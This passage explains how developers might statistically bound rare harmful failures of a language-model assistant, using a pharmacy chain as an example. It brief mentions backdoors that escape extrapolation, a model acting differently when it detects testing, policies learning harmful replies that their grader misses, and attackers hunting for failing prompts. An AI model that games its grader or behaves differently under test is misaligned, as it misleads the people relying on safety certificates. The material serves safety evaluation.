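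The same arithmetic applies to language models, but the bottleneck is checking the answers rather than running the tests. A flight-control program has to process ten or more inputs a second for years, whereas developers can run thousands of copies of a chatbot in parallel, each faster than any customer types. Butler and Finelli note that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. They add that someone must also determine whether each answer is correct. A limit of one failure per billion conversations requires 3 billion conversations without a failure. At a minute each, grading them would occupy 25,000 people for a year, and the chain would need 300 years to collect that many real conversations.

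Littlewood and Strigini blame a "paucity of evidence" and doubt that better mathematics can make up for it. One alternative is to design the rest of the system so that it doesn't depend on such a reliable program. They cite British nuclear industry guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, so any further reliability must come from separate safety mechanisms.

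### Adding prior evidence conservatively

Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer is an extreme case, because developers usually know something about a system before testing it. A prior can include that knowledge, but a prior chosen for convenience can decide the answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a cautious alternative, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is at most one in a million. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the worst result.

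For a single belief of this kind the calculation is short. Let θ be the prior probability that the rate is at most a, and let b be the target, with a below b. The worst prior puts all of θ at exactly a and the rest just above b, where a missed target is hardest to detect. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate meets the target is at least

θ(1 − a)ⁿ / [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With a at one in a million and b at 1 in 100,000, the chain needs this many clean conversations to reach a probability of 95%:

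| Prior probability that the rate is at most one in a million | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

With strong prior evidence, the chain would need over 200,000 fewer conversations. Unlike a confidence level, the result is also the probability that the assistant meets the target, which is what most people want to know. But the reduction is only as trustworthy as the 90% figure, and it is hard to see what could justify that for a newly trained language model.

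The belief must also refer to a rate well below the target. If the assessor will say only that the rate is probably at most 1 in 100,000, then a equals b, the formula reduces to θ, and no amount of clean testing raises it. The worst prior in that case puts all the probability right at the target, where tests can't distinguish a system that meets the target from one that misses it.

Salako and Muhammad's own theorem concerns the probability that the next m uses all succeed. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is at most one in a million and has seen 300,000 clean conversations. Their equations then give a probability of at least 89% that the next 100,000 will also be clean, compared with 75% for Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer. The worst prior puts the assessor's remaining 10% of belief on a failure rate of about 4 in a million. A much higher rate would probably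 have caused a failure during the test, and a much lower one would be unlikely to cause one afterwards.

These calculations still assume independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad point to earlier work in which small departures from independence mattered a lot. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the prior evidence is weak and the assessor can't rule out dependence between tests, a growing run of successes can eventually lower conservative confidence in the system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that under other beliefs, doubts about independence hardly change the answer, so an assessor has to work out which situation applies.

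Prior evidence can also come from the release itself. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how a company can deploy a few self-driving cars at first and expand as they accumulate safe operation. The chain could likewise start with a few shops, which would limit the harm while there is little evidence.

### Extrapolating from near-failures

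A good response to a prompt doesn't show how likely a bad one was. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This method can tell apart prompts with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion, which a pass-or-fail test treats almost identically.

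The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the test set, and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is among the prompts.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the trend is a straight line, −ln p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity. The worst 1 in 100,000 prompts would then have elicitation probabilities of at least 1.7%, although no prompt in the test had a probability near that.

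Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts asking for each of 19 pieces of information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They mostly measured the model's probability of producing one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, some of the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of thousands. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of about 250-fold.

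For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The straight-line method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the bell-curve method 72%. A 95% upper confidence bound should do so at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts cannot replace one.

The straight line is an assumption about the tail of the distribution. In extreme-value theory, the largest of many independent values follows, under fairly general conditions, one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight far enough into the tail. Their reason is an intuition, based on an analogy with how language models improve with more training. The assumption can fail if the model has a hidden backdoor, because the ten riskiest ordinary prompts contain no trace of it and extrapolating from them would miss the danger.

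The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and the experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000. Within those limits it is useful as a warning, because a developer who sees the trend pointing towards failures can act before any customer is harmed.

### Making failures more common

Testers can also make failures more common during testing and then correct for it. In importance sampling, they draw responses from a modified model that fails more often. They weight each failure by the original model's probability of giving that response divided by the modified model's. If the modified model produces a certain harmful reply 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average, the resulting estimate equals the original model's failure rate, provided the modified model can produce every failure that the original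 can.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026) explains what goes wrong when the modified model rarely produces some kinds of failure. Suppose testers train a model to recommend dangerous doses, but it hardly ever fails to send a customer to hospital. Most test runs would then miss nearly all the harmful omissions and give far too low an estimate of the failure rate. In a rare run, an omission would appear with an enormous weight and push the estimate far too high. This is the same coverage problem that arises in policy optimisation, and it may not show in the test results.

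*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and one in a billion by splitting a rare event into steps. A one-in-a-billion event could be split into nine steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before, so that each needs only a modest sample. The method needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues use the model's internal activity as this score. They sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift sampling towards half-written responses that seem to be heading for failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks, including with large modern models. But an estimate is weaker than a bound, and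 it can miss routes to failure that the score does not detect.

### Estimating failure from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, hopes to calculate how often the network would fail by using its weights, without any sampling. Similarly, a mathematician can find the area under a curve from its formula without measuring points on it. This approach, which ARC calls mechanistic estimation, could in principle reveal a type of failure that has never occurred in any test.

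ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, comes from its post *Competing with sampling*. As *AlgZoo*, another ARC post, states it, some mechanistic method can always match or beat random sampling's average squared error with the same amount of computation, if it has suitable advice. The advice could be a record of how training shaped the network. The claim is bold because it implies, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

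*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for a simple case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The networks in the paper have random weights and receive random inputs from a bell curve. The algorithm describes the inputs by their averages, their correlations and higher-order measures of how far they depart from a bell curve. It then calculates how each layer changes these numbers, through to the output, without running the network on any input.

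For a network with n units per layer and a target squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so the algorithm's advantage grows as layers get wider. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions (the rules units apply to their inputs) and a small enough target error. In experiments with 256 units per layer and a more common activation function, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

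The researchers also estimated how often an output unit would exceed a high threshold, which is a rare event. Sampling 5,695 inputs gives a worse estimate than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, around 1 in 570,000. A test in which the event never occurred would need about 1.7 million inputs to put an upper limit of 1 in 570,000 on its probability.

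This result is remarkable, but it gives a different kind of guarantee from the zero-failure bound. The theorem limits the squared error averaged over random networks, so at most 5% of random networks have an error more than about 4.5 times the root-mean-square value. This doesn't cover a trained assistant, whose weights aren't drawn at random. Average squared error is also an undemanding measure for rare events, as *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out. If an assistant fails once in 100,000 conversations, an estimate of zero is off by only 0.00001, and sampling needs more than 100,000 conversations to do better. With fewer conversations, a method could match sampling by always answering zero.

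*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, June 2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, lists what ARC still needs. It needs estimators for many more kinds of network, and tools that detect structure as training adds it and turn it into advice. It also needs a way to handle real inputs, which have no formula and exist only as a large collection of examples, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour to estimate against. Winer lists a fifth item as optional, a check on whether outputs look good for the right reasons.

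ARC's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the extension to trained networks as work in progress and essential for practical use. Even if that work succeeded, the last two requirements would still apply to the pharmacy chain. No formula describes what customers will ask next winter or defines a seriously harmful reply, so the chain would have to collect conversations and have people judge them.

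## What happens when a model grades the tests, or the tests are reused?

Grading 300,000 conversations by hand would keep about a dozen people busy for a year, so developers often have another language model do the grading. They also tend to rerun the same test after each change to the assistant. Both practices can invalidate the bounds in the previous section, which assume that the verdicts are correct and that nobody changes or chooses the assistant in response to the test.

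### A certificate from a learned grader

High-confidence safe RLHF puts an automated grader inside a formal guarantee. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference training described earlier.) It builds on an idea from Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, who wanted users of a learning algorithm to be able to name an undesirable behaviour and set a limit on it. If g measures how far a solution exceeds the limit, the algorithm must satisfy

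P(g(solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

whatever distribution the data come from. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, their algorithm never returned a policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, whereas an ordinary algorithm often did.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adapted this to language models. They fit two scoring models to separate sets of human comparisons, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. The method then has four steps:

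1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
2. Train the policy for high reward, subject to the constraint that its average cost plus a margin stays below a threshold τ. The margin is at least twice the one the final test will add, so that the policy is likely to pass.
3. Generate a reply to each of m held-out prompts, score the replies with the cost model, and compute the upper confidence bound U = C̄ + t × s/√m. Here C̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the scores, and t is about 1.28 for 90% confidence and large m.
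4. Return the policy if U is at most τ. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

The theorem guarantees that the method has at most a δ probability of returning a policy whose true average cost exceeds τ. Returning "no solution found" counts as safe, so an algorithm that always returned it would also satisfy the theorem.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method at 90% confidence on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, all small by current standards. On the smallest, they ran the procedure 30 times, resampling 1,000 training prompts each time. Every candidate passed, and none was unsafe on a large separate data set. If the trials were independent, 30 successes would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less than 10% of the time. They are not quite independent, because they all resample the same data set.

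The new method was compared on Llama 3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has a cost constraint but no margin or final test. In one run at each of five thresholds, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. A GPT-4 model judged the new method's replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

### What the certificate covers

The theorem bounds the average output of the cost model, which can be low even when many replies are harmful. If 90% of replies have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 20, the average is −2.5 and the policy can pass with τ = 0. In the experiments, the cost model scored 1% to 3% of the new method's replies as harmful, at least 1,000 times the rate the pharmacy chain wants.

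The threshold is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues fit the cost model with the plain Bradley–Terry formula, which determines only the differences between costs. Adding 10 to every cost would fit the data equally well but could turn a pass into a failure. Safe RLHF adds terms that push the costs of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

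Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that when Safe RLHF's cost model is trained, k replies to a prompt yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one of their examples, the cost model scored a refusal to help someone obtain sensitive government data as unsafe. Their alternative, a classifier trained directly on safe and unsafe labels, agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time.

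The bound also assumes that the average cost follows a bell curve. This is probably close to true with 4,000 held-out prompts and moderate scores, but not if a few replies have enormous costs. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". Clipping the scores to between −20 and 20 and using Hoeffding's inequality would remove the assumption, but for costs with a standard deviation of 5 it would widen the margin from 0.10 to about 0.68.

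A Seldonian algorithm can certify only what it returns. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such an algorithm can't regulate a model that someone else has already trained.

### False alarms and missed harms

A developer can bound a rate instead of an average by having the grader give each reply a yes-or-no verdict and applying the exact binomial limit. That limit applies to the rate of flagged replies, which depends on two properties of the grader. Its sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a harmful reply. Its specificity, c, is the probability that it passes a harmless one. If p is the true rate of harmful replies, the rate of flags is

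q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Suppose the grader catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If the assistant does harm at the chain's target rate of 1 in 100,000, the grader flags about 50,000 harmless replies and 100 harmful ones in 10 million conversations. The flag rate is 0.501%, compared with 0.5% for an assistant that never does harm. Grading more conversations doesn't bring the flag rate down from about 500 times the target, so the grader can't confirm the target rate by itself.

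Missed harms lower the apparent rate of harm, just as they do with human reviewers. If a grader has no false alarms but misses half the harms, an assistant that gives two seriously harmful replies per 100,000 conversations will appear to give one, which exactly meets the target.

Graders can agree with people much less often than in these examples. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 made the same choice as humans on 68% of about 55,000 pairs of chatbot replies. Choosing between replies is partly a matter of taste, so a grader looking for clear medical errors may do far better. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites several studies in which automated judges remained inaccurate even after researchers improved their prompts or fine-tuned them on human labels.

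### Correcting for the grader's errors

Solving the equation above for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12% of replies, the corrected rate is 0.07/0.85, or about 8.2%.

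The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so people must label some replies that the grader has also judged. If the grader judges n replies, and people label m₀ harmless replies and m₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Automated grading is cheap, so n can be very large, but increasing n shrinks only the first term. Suppose the chain's grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, and people label 10,000 harmless replies. The second term alone gives a standard error of about 79 per 100,000, while the target is 1 per 100,000. Reducing the 95% margin to 1 per 100,000 would take about 170 million human labels, whereas testing with human graders alone takes 300,000 labels.

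Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test of whether the failure rate is below a limit. They convert the limit into a flag rate, then lower it to allow for uncertainty about the grader. They also derive the condition under which this test beats using the human labels alone. If a model fails 20% of the time and the limit is 25%, a grader with 90% sensitivity helps if it wrongly flags fewer than about 11% of good replies. When the failure rate and the limit are both about 1 in 100,000, the same condition allows only about 7 wrong flags per million good replies.

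Feng and colleagues' guarantee is approximate, although the abstract describes it as holding for finite samples. The theorem adds an error to the stated 5% chance of certifying a bad model, and part of that error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labelled failures. With 25 labelled failures, that part is 0.2 (1/√25) ignoring constants, which is four times the stated 5%. The test kept to 5% in their experiments, but they acknowledge that the approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare.

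The chain would do better to have people read everything the grader flags. This removes the false alarms, so only missed harms matter. Suppose the chain has shown with 97.5% confidence that the grader catches at least half of all harmful replies. It must then show, with the same confidence, that harms the grader catches occur at most once in 200,000 conversations. That takes about 740,000 conversations with no confirmed harm, but people would read only about 3,700 flagged replies. Together, the two results would show with at least 95% confidence that harm occurs at most once in 100,000 conversations.

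The grader's sensitivity is hard to measure. Catching 15 out of 20 harmful replies would show that its sensitivity is at least 50%. At the target rate, however, 20 harmful replies turn up in about 2 million conversations, and someone would have to find them without relying on the grader. Staff could write harmful replies instead, but the grader may catch these more easily than real ones.

### A few human labels and many automated ones

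Prediction-powered inference doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a small random sample of replies, and the grader judges both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is

λ × (grader's average on the large sample) + average of (human label − λ × grader's label) on the small sample

The second part corrects the grader's bias, and λ controls how much weight the grader's verdicts get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the grader is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

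Suppose the chain wants to know how often replies are confusing, which is a fairly common fault. People label 1,000 replies and find 9% of them confusing. The grader flags 13% of the same replies. It misses confusing replies that make up 2% of the sample and wrongly flags another 6%, so it agrees with people on 92%. It also flags 12% of 100,000 other replies. The best λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 8.5%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 1,600 human labels alone, so the 100,000 automated labels add about as much precision as 600 more human labels would.

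With unlimited automated labels and the best λ, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and automated labels. In the example, ρ² is 0.37. When seriously harmful replies occur at the target rate, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false-alarm rate has a ρ² of about 0.0016, which would save the chain roughly one human label in 600. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns that developers may add noisy automated labels because they believe the labels cannot hurt, and calls this "misplaced optimism".

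The choice between the methods depends on which human labels are available. Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about the kinds of mistakes the grader makes, but the labelled replies must come from the same population as the rest. The sensitivity correction allows harmful and harmless examples to be collected separately. Lee and colleagues show that this correction can remain unbiased when the labelled and test data differ, for instance in their share of harmful replies, whereas prediction-powered estimates can become biased. But the correction requires the grader's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both sets. Neither method can correct mistakes in the human labels.

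Most prediction-powered evaluation methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). That paper's method for ranking models by pairwise comparisons doesn't need this assumption.

### Picking the best of 20

Suppose the chain trains 20 versions of its assistant, each with a true harm rate just over 1 in 100,000, and tests each on a separate set of 300,000 conversations. Each version has about a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the chain then releases a version that had no failures and quotes the usual 95% limit, it will have certified an assistant that misses the target.

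Selection also distorts the results for common faults. If all 20 versions make errors in 10% of replies and the chain tests each on 500 replies, the best one will typically have a measured error rate of about 7.5%. The usual 95% upper limit for that result is about 9.7%, which is below the true rate.

Many published comparisons don't include a bound. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

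The simplest remedy is to choose a version using one sample and test it on a fresh one. The usual limit then holds however many versions there were. *ProxyGuard* (2026) applies the same rule to synthetic and other substitute data sets, so researchers who use held-out data for tuning cannot also use those data to justify the final claim.

Retraining until a model passes can raise the chance of accepting an unsafe one, even if every test uses fresh data. In high-confidence safe RLHF, an unsafe candidate has up to a 10% chance of passing the final test. If the developer retrains after each "no solution found" and tests on new held-out prompts every time, the chance that at least one of seven unsafe candidates passes is up to 52%.

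The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error among the attempts. With 20 versions and an overall confidence of 95%, each version must pass at 99.75% confidence, which takes about 600,000 clean conversations instead of 300,000. The correction is valid even if all the versions answer the same prompts. But people would have to grade up to 12 million replies, so it takes much less grading to pick one version with a smaller test and then run a fresh test on that version.

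The correction also works when developers learn only whether each version passed and stop at the first one that passes, because a failure gives them no details to train on. If they train on the failed conversations, the next version depends on the particular test sample. The correction would then have to cover every version that could have resulted, which makes the bound vacuous, as it is for training data.

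### Tests that can stop at any time

An always-valid sequential test lets developers check the results as often as they like. Let b be the limit on the rate of harmful replies, and let a be a lower rate that the chain hopes its assistant achieves. The score starts at 1. The chain multiplies it by (1 − a)/(1 − b), which is slightly more than 1, after each harmless reply, and by a/b after each harmful one.

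If the true rate is b or higher, the expected score never increases. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chain can therefore certify the assistant with 95% confidence as soon as the score reaches 20.

With b at 1 in 100,000 and a at one in a million, each harmful reply divides the score by ten. The test compares with the fixed plans in the previous section as follows:

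| Harmful replies found | Conversations, fixed plan | Conversations, sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 333,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 589,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 | 845,000 |

The fixed plans are shorter, but the chain has to commit to one row before it starts. With the sequential test, the chain can continue after a failure without lowering the confidence level. The verdicts must still be correct, and the chain must test the same version of the assistant throughout.

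### When training and testing share a grader

High-confidence safe RLHF trains the policy against a cost model and then tests it with the same cost model. The held-out prompts show whether low costs extend to new prompts, but not whether the policy has learned to give harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 harmful replies per 10,000, and the grader catches 90 of them. Suppose training against the grader then removes 99% of the harmful replies the grader catches and none of those it misses. Harmful replies fall to 10.9 per 10,000, but the grader catches only 0.9 of these, so its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to about 8%. A developer who corrects the new flag rate using the old sensitivity would report one harmful reply per 10,000, about a tenth of the true figure.

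*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 analysis of a broad family of alignment methods with probabilistic guarantees, describes a general form of this failure. Relying on proxy data, such as inferred feedback or the verdicts of learned evaluators, can create dependencies that violate the assumptions behind a certificate, so a system can appear certified while violating its safety constraint. *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment* finds a similar problem for fairness constraints, particularly when AI models supply the feedback. Each paper also derives conditions under which valid guarantees can be recovered.

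The proof for high-confidence safe RLHF treats the held-out costs as independent because the cost model applies the same fixed function to each prompt and reply. If developers had used the held-out prompts to fit the cost model, that function would depend on the test data, and the argument would fail.

Even a separately trained grader can invalidate the guarantee, because all the verdicts share its mistakes. Suppose there is a 30% chance that training produces a grader that overlooks a certain drug interaction in all 300,000 test conversations. An assistant whose only serious fault is mishandling that interaction then has at least a 30% chance of passing, not 5%, however long the test is. The chain can reduce this risk by measuring the grader's sensitivity on the final assistant's replies, using human labels that were not used to train either model.

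### Holding out requirements as well as examples

A single grader, however accurate, measures only one version of what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's Aligned-PAC learning framework extends held-out testing from examples to requirements. Developers train on some requirements from a population and test on others. The 600-requirement certificate described earlier puts an upper bound on the share of requirements that a model misses by a wide margin. Another of their theorems estimates how much success on the training requirements overstates success on the whole population.

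For each requirement, the theorem takes the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the pass mark and squares it, counting zero if the model passes. The misalignment gap is the average of this quantity over the population minus its average over the training requirements. To estimate the gap to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the simple method needs

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements, with k = 1/ε examples of each (both rounded up)

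It also draws N times from the training requirements, with k new examples each time. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples in total.

An error of 0.1 is large on this squared scale. A model that misses every pass mark by 0.3 has an average squared violation of 0.09, so the estimate might not distinguish it from a model that meets every requirement. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, the number of requirements must grow with the inverse square of the error for any method, even one with the exact score on each requirement it draws.

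The paper also gives a more elaborate method whose total number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error. With the constants in the proof, this method needs about 4 million examples at ε = 0.1, far more than the simple method. It needs fewer examples than the simple method only when ε is below about 0.0015.

The 600-requirement certificate is more practical but too coarse for rare harms, because it does not count any miss smaller than 0.1. With a margin of 1 in 100,000, the same formula gives a sample size of about 3.5 billion examples per requirement.

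The framework includes a training method that repeatedly retrains the model with more weight on the requirements it fails, then picks one of the resulting models at random for each use. The method provably meets every training requirement, in expected loss, if a single model could meet them all by some margin and if training always finds a nearly optimal model for the current weighting of the requirements. With 1,000 requirements and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, the theorem guarantees this after about 32,000 rounds of training. It is still an open question how many training requirements a model needs before its success extends to unseen ones.

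### Can anyone draw requirements at random?

Nobody has a list of everything people want from an assistant, so developers can only sample from narrower lists. For example, the pharmacy chain could treat each entry in a drug-interaction database as a requirement and draw 600 at random. The theorem would then apply to the interactions in that database, but not to overdoses or unrecorded interactions.

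Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate requirements from a description of the intended behaviour. A fixed generator with independent random draws defines a distribution, so the theorem would hold for the requirements it tends to produce. They acknowledge that the generator and the model under test might share blind spots, and that near-duplicates could crowd out other important requirements. A generator that adapted to the model's failures might find better requirements, but its draws would no longer come from a fixed distribution.

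How the requirements are weighted matters as much as which ones are listed. If sending customers with an overdose to emergency care is one of 1,000 equally weighted requirements, 600 random draws have a 55% chance of never selecting it. An assistant that always failed it could still satisfy the certificate, which allows it to fail 1% of the requirements badly. Random sampling works reasonably well for a long list of requirements of similar importance, but the chain should test the assistant's response to overdoses separately, with enough overdose conversations to bound that failure rate directly.

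## When do test results stop applying after release?

A statistical bound from testing applies only to conversations like those in the test. After release, customers ask new questions, and some people search for prompts that make the assistant fail. The assistant may also behave differently if it can tell tests from real use.

### How much can a change in inputs matter?

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the test inputs come from distribution P and the inputs in use come from Q, then

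failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + total variation distance between P and Q

This follows from the definition, because the inputs on which the model fails are one such set. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) studied the problem for classifiers. Its bound, as restated in *f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021), includes a term for changes in what counts as the right answer. For example, if a regulator announces a new drug interaction in March, a reply that graders passed in February can become harmful even if customers' questions stay the same.

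Suppose the pharmacy chain tests its assistant on 600,000 conversations and finds no seriously harmful replies. With 95% confidence, the failure rate in the test population is at most 0.5 per 100,000. The chain's target is 1 per 100,000, so it can allow a distance of at most 0.5 per 100,000. If a new weight-loss drug then comes up in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and nobody could have asked about it during the test, the distance is at least 100 per 100,000, which raises the bound to about 100 times the target.

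The assistant might handle the new drug perfectly well, but the bound allows for it failing every time, which is why *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls this kind of bound over-pessimistic. Ben-David and colleagues also derived a tighter bound that counts only the differences a given class of classifiers could detect. This helps when the class is simple, but probably not much for large neural networks, which can detect almost any difference.

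### Can samples show that the distance is small?

To estimate the distance by comparing old conversations with new ones, the chain could need far more conversations than it can collect. *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that if there are S possible inputs, a reliable estimate takes more than about S/ln S samples in the worst case. Ten-word messages from a vocabulary of 1,000 words already give 10³⁰ possibilities, so the worst case requires more than 10²⁸ messages. For continuous distributions, the paper cites a result which implies that any estimate can be off by nearly 0.5 on average, however large the sample, which is about as far off as always answering 0.5 could be.

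Samples can show that the distance between old and new conversations is large, since a program that reliably distinguishes the two proves that they differ. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that the distance is below 1 in 100,000. Before release, the comparison also can't include next year's conversations, because they don't exist yet.

### Reweighting the test

The chain can do better if it knows exactly how the mix of conversations will change. Suppose customers over 65 account for 20% of the pilot's conversations and will account for 40% of next year's. The chain can weight each pilot conversation, as in importance sampling, by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is 2 for customers over 65 and 0.75 for everyone else.

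If no weight is larger than W, next year's rate is also at most W times the pilot's. The largest weight here is 2, so 600,000 clean conversations would be enough to certify the chain's target, compared with 300,000 if the mix stayed the same.

According to lecture slides by Mohri, this kind of correction requires that every input that can occur in use could also have occurred in the test, and that the right answer to each input stays the same. Questions about a drug that didn't exist during the pilot break the first condition, so no weighting of the test results can correct for them.

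The weights must also be correct. In the example, they are correct only if customers over 65 ask the same questions in the same proportions next year as in the pilot. Using samples to estimate a weight for every possible message is about as hard as estimating the distance. Conformal methods that correct for a known shift use the same weights, so they have the same difficulty.

Reweighting is most reliable when the developer caused the difference. If the chain includes ten times the usual share of overdose conversations in its test, it knows the weights because it chose them. But large weights require many more test conversations. If questions about flu rise from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 20, they have a weight of 50, and the simple bound requires 15 million clean conversations. Collecting more flu questions for the test would take much less work.

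### People who look for failures

If an attacker keeps sending one harmful prompt, the distance between the attacker's input distribution and that of ordinary traffic is nearly 1. The bound then allows a failure rate of 100%, and the attacker may well reach it.

A few attackers can also raise the average failure rate. If 1 in 1,000 conversations uses an attack prompt that works 10% of the time, those conversations alone produce 10 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations, ten times the chain's target. A low failure rate doesn't make a working prompt especially hard to find, either. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, someone who automates 100,000 ordinary conversations has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and can then share the prompt that caused it.

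Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that covers every sufficiently small change to an input, including changes chosen by an attacker. One version for text uses a filter that labels messages as safe or harmful:

1. Make many copies of a message, each showing a random selection of its words and hiding the others.
2. Have the filter label every copy.
3. Use the most common label.

Suppose a message has 100 words, each copy shows 10 of them, and the filter labels 95% of copies harmful. If an attacker replaces any five words, 58% of copies will show none of the replacements. Labels can change on at most the other 42%, so the filter still labels at least 53% of copies harmful and the result stays the same. With six replacements, the guaranteed share falls to 47%, and the certificate no longer holds.

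The developer estimates the 95% from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a confidence level. Unlike the bounds above, the guarantee needs no assumption about who the customers are or what they intend, because its randomness comes entirely from the developer's choice of which words to hide.

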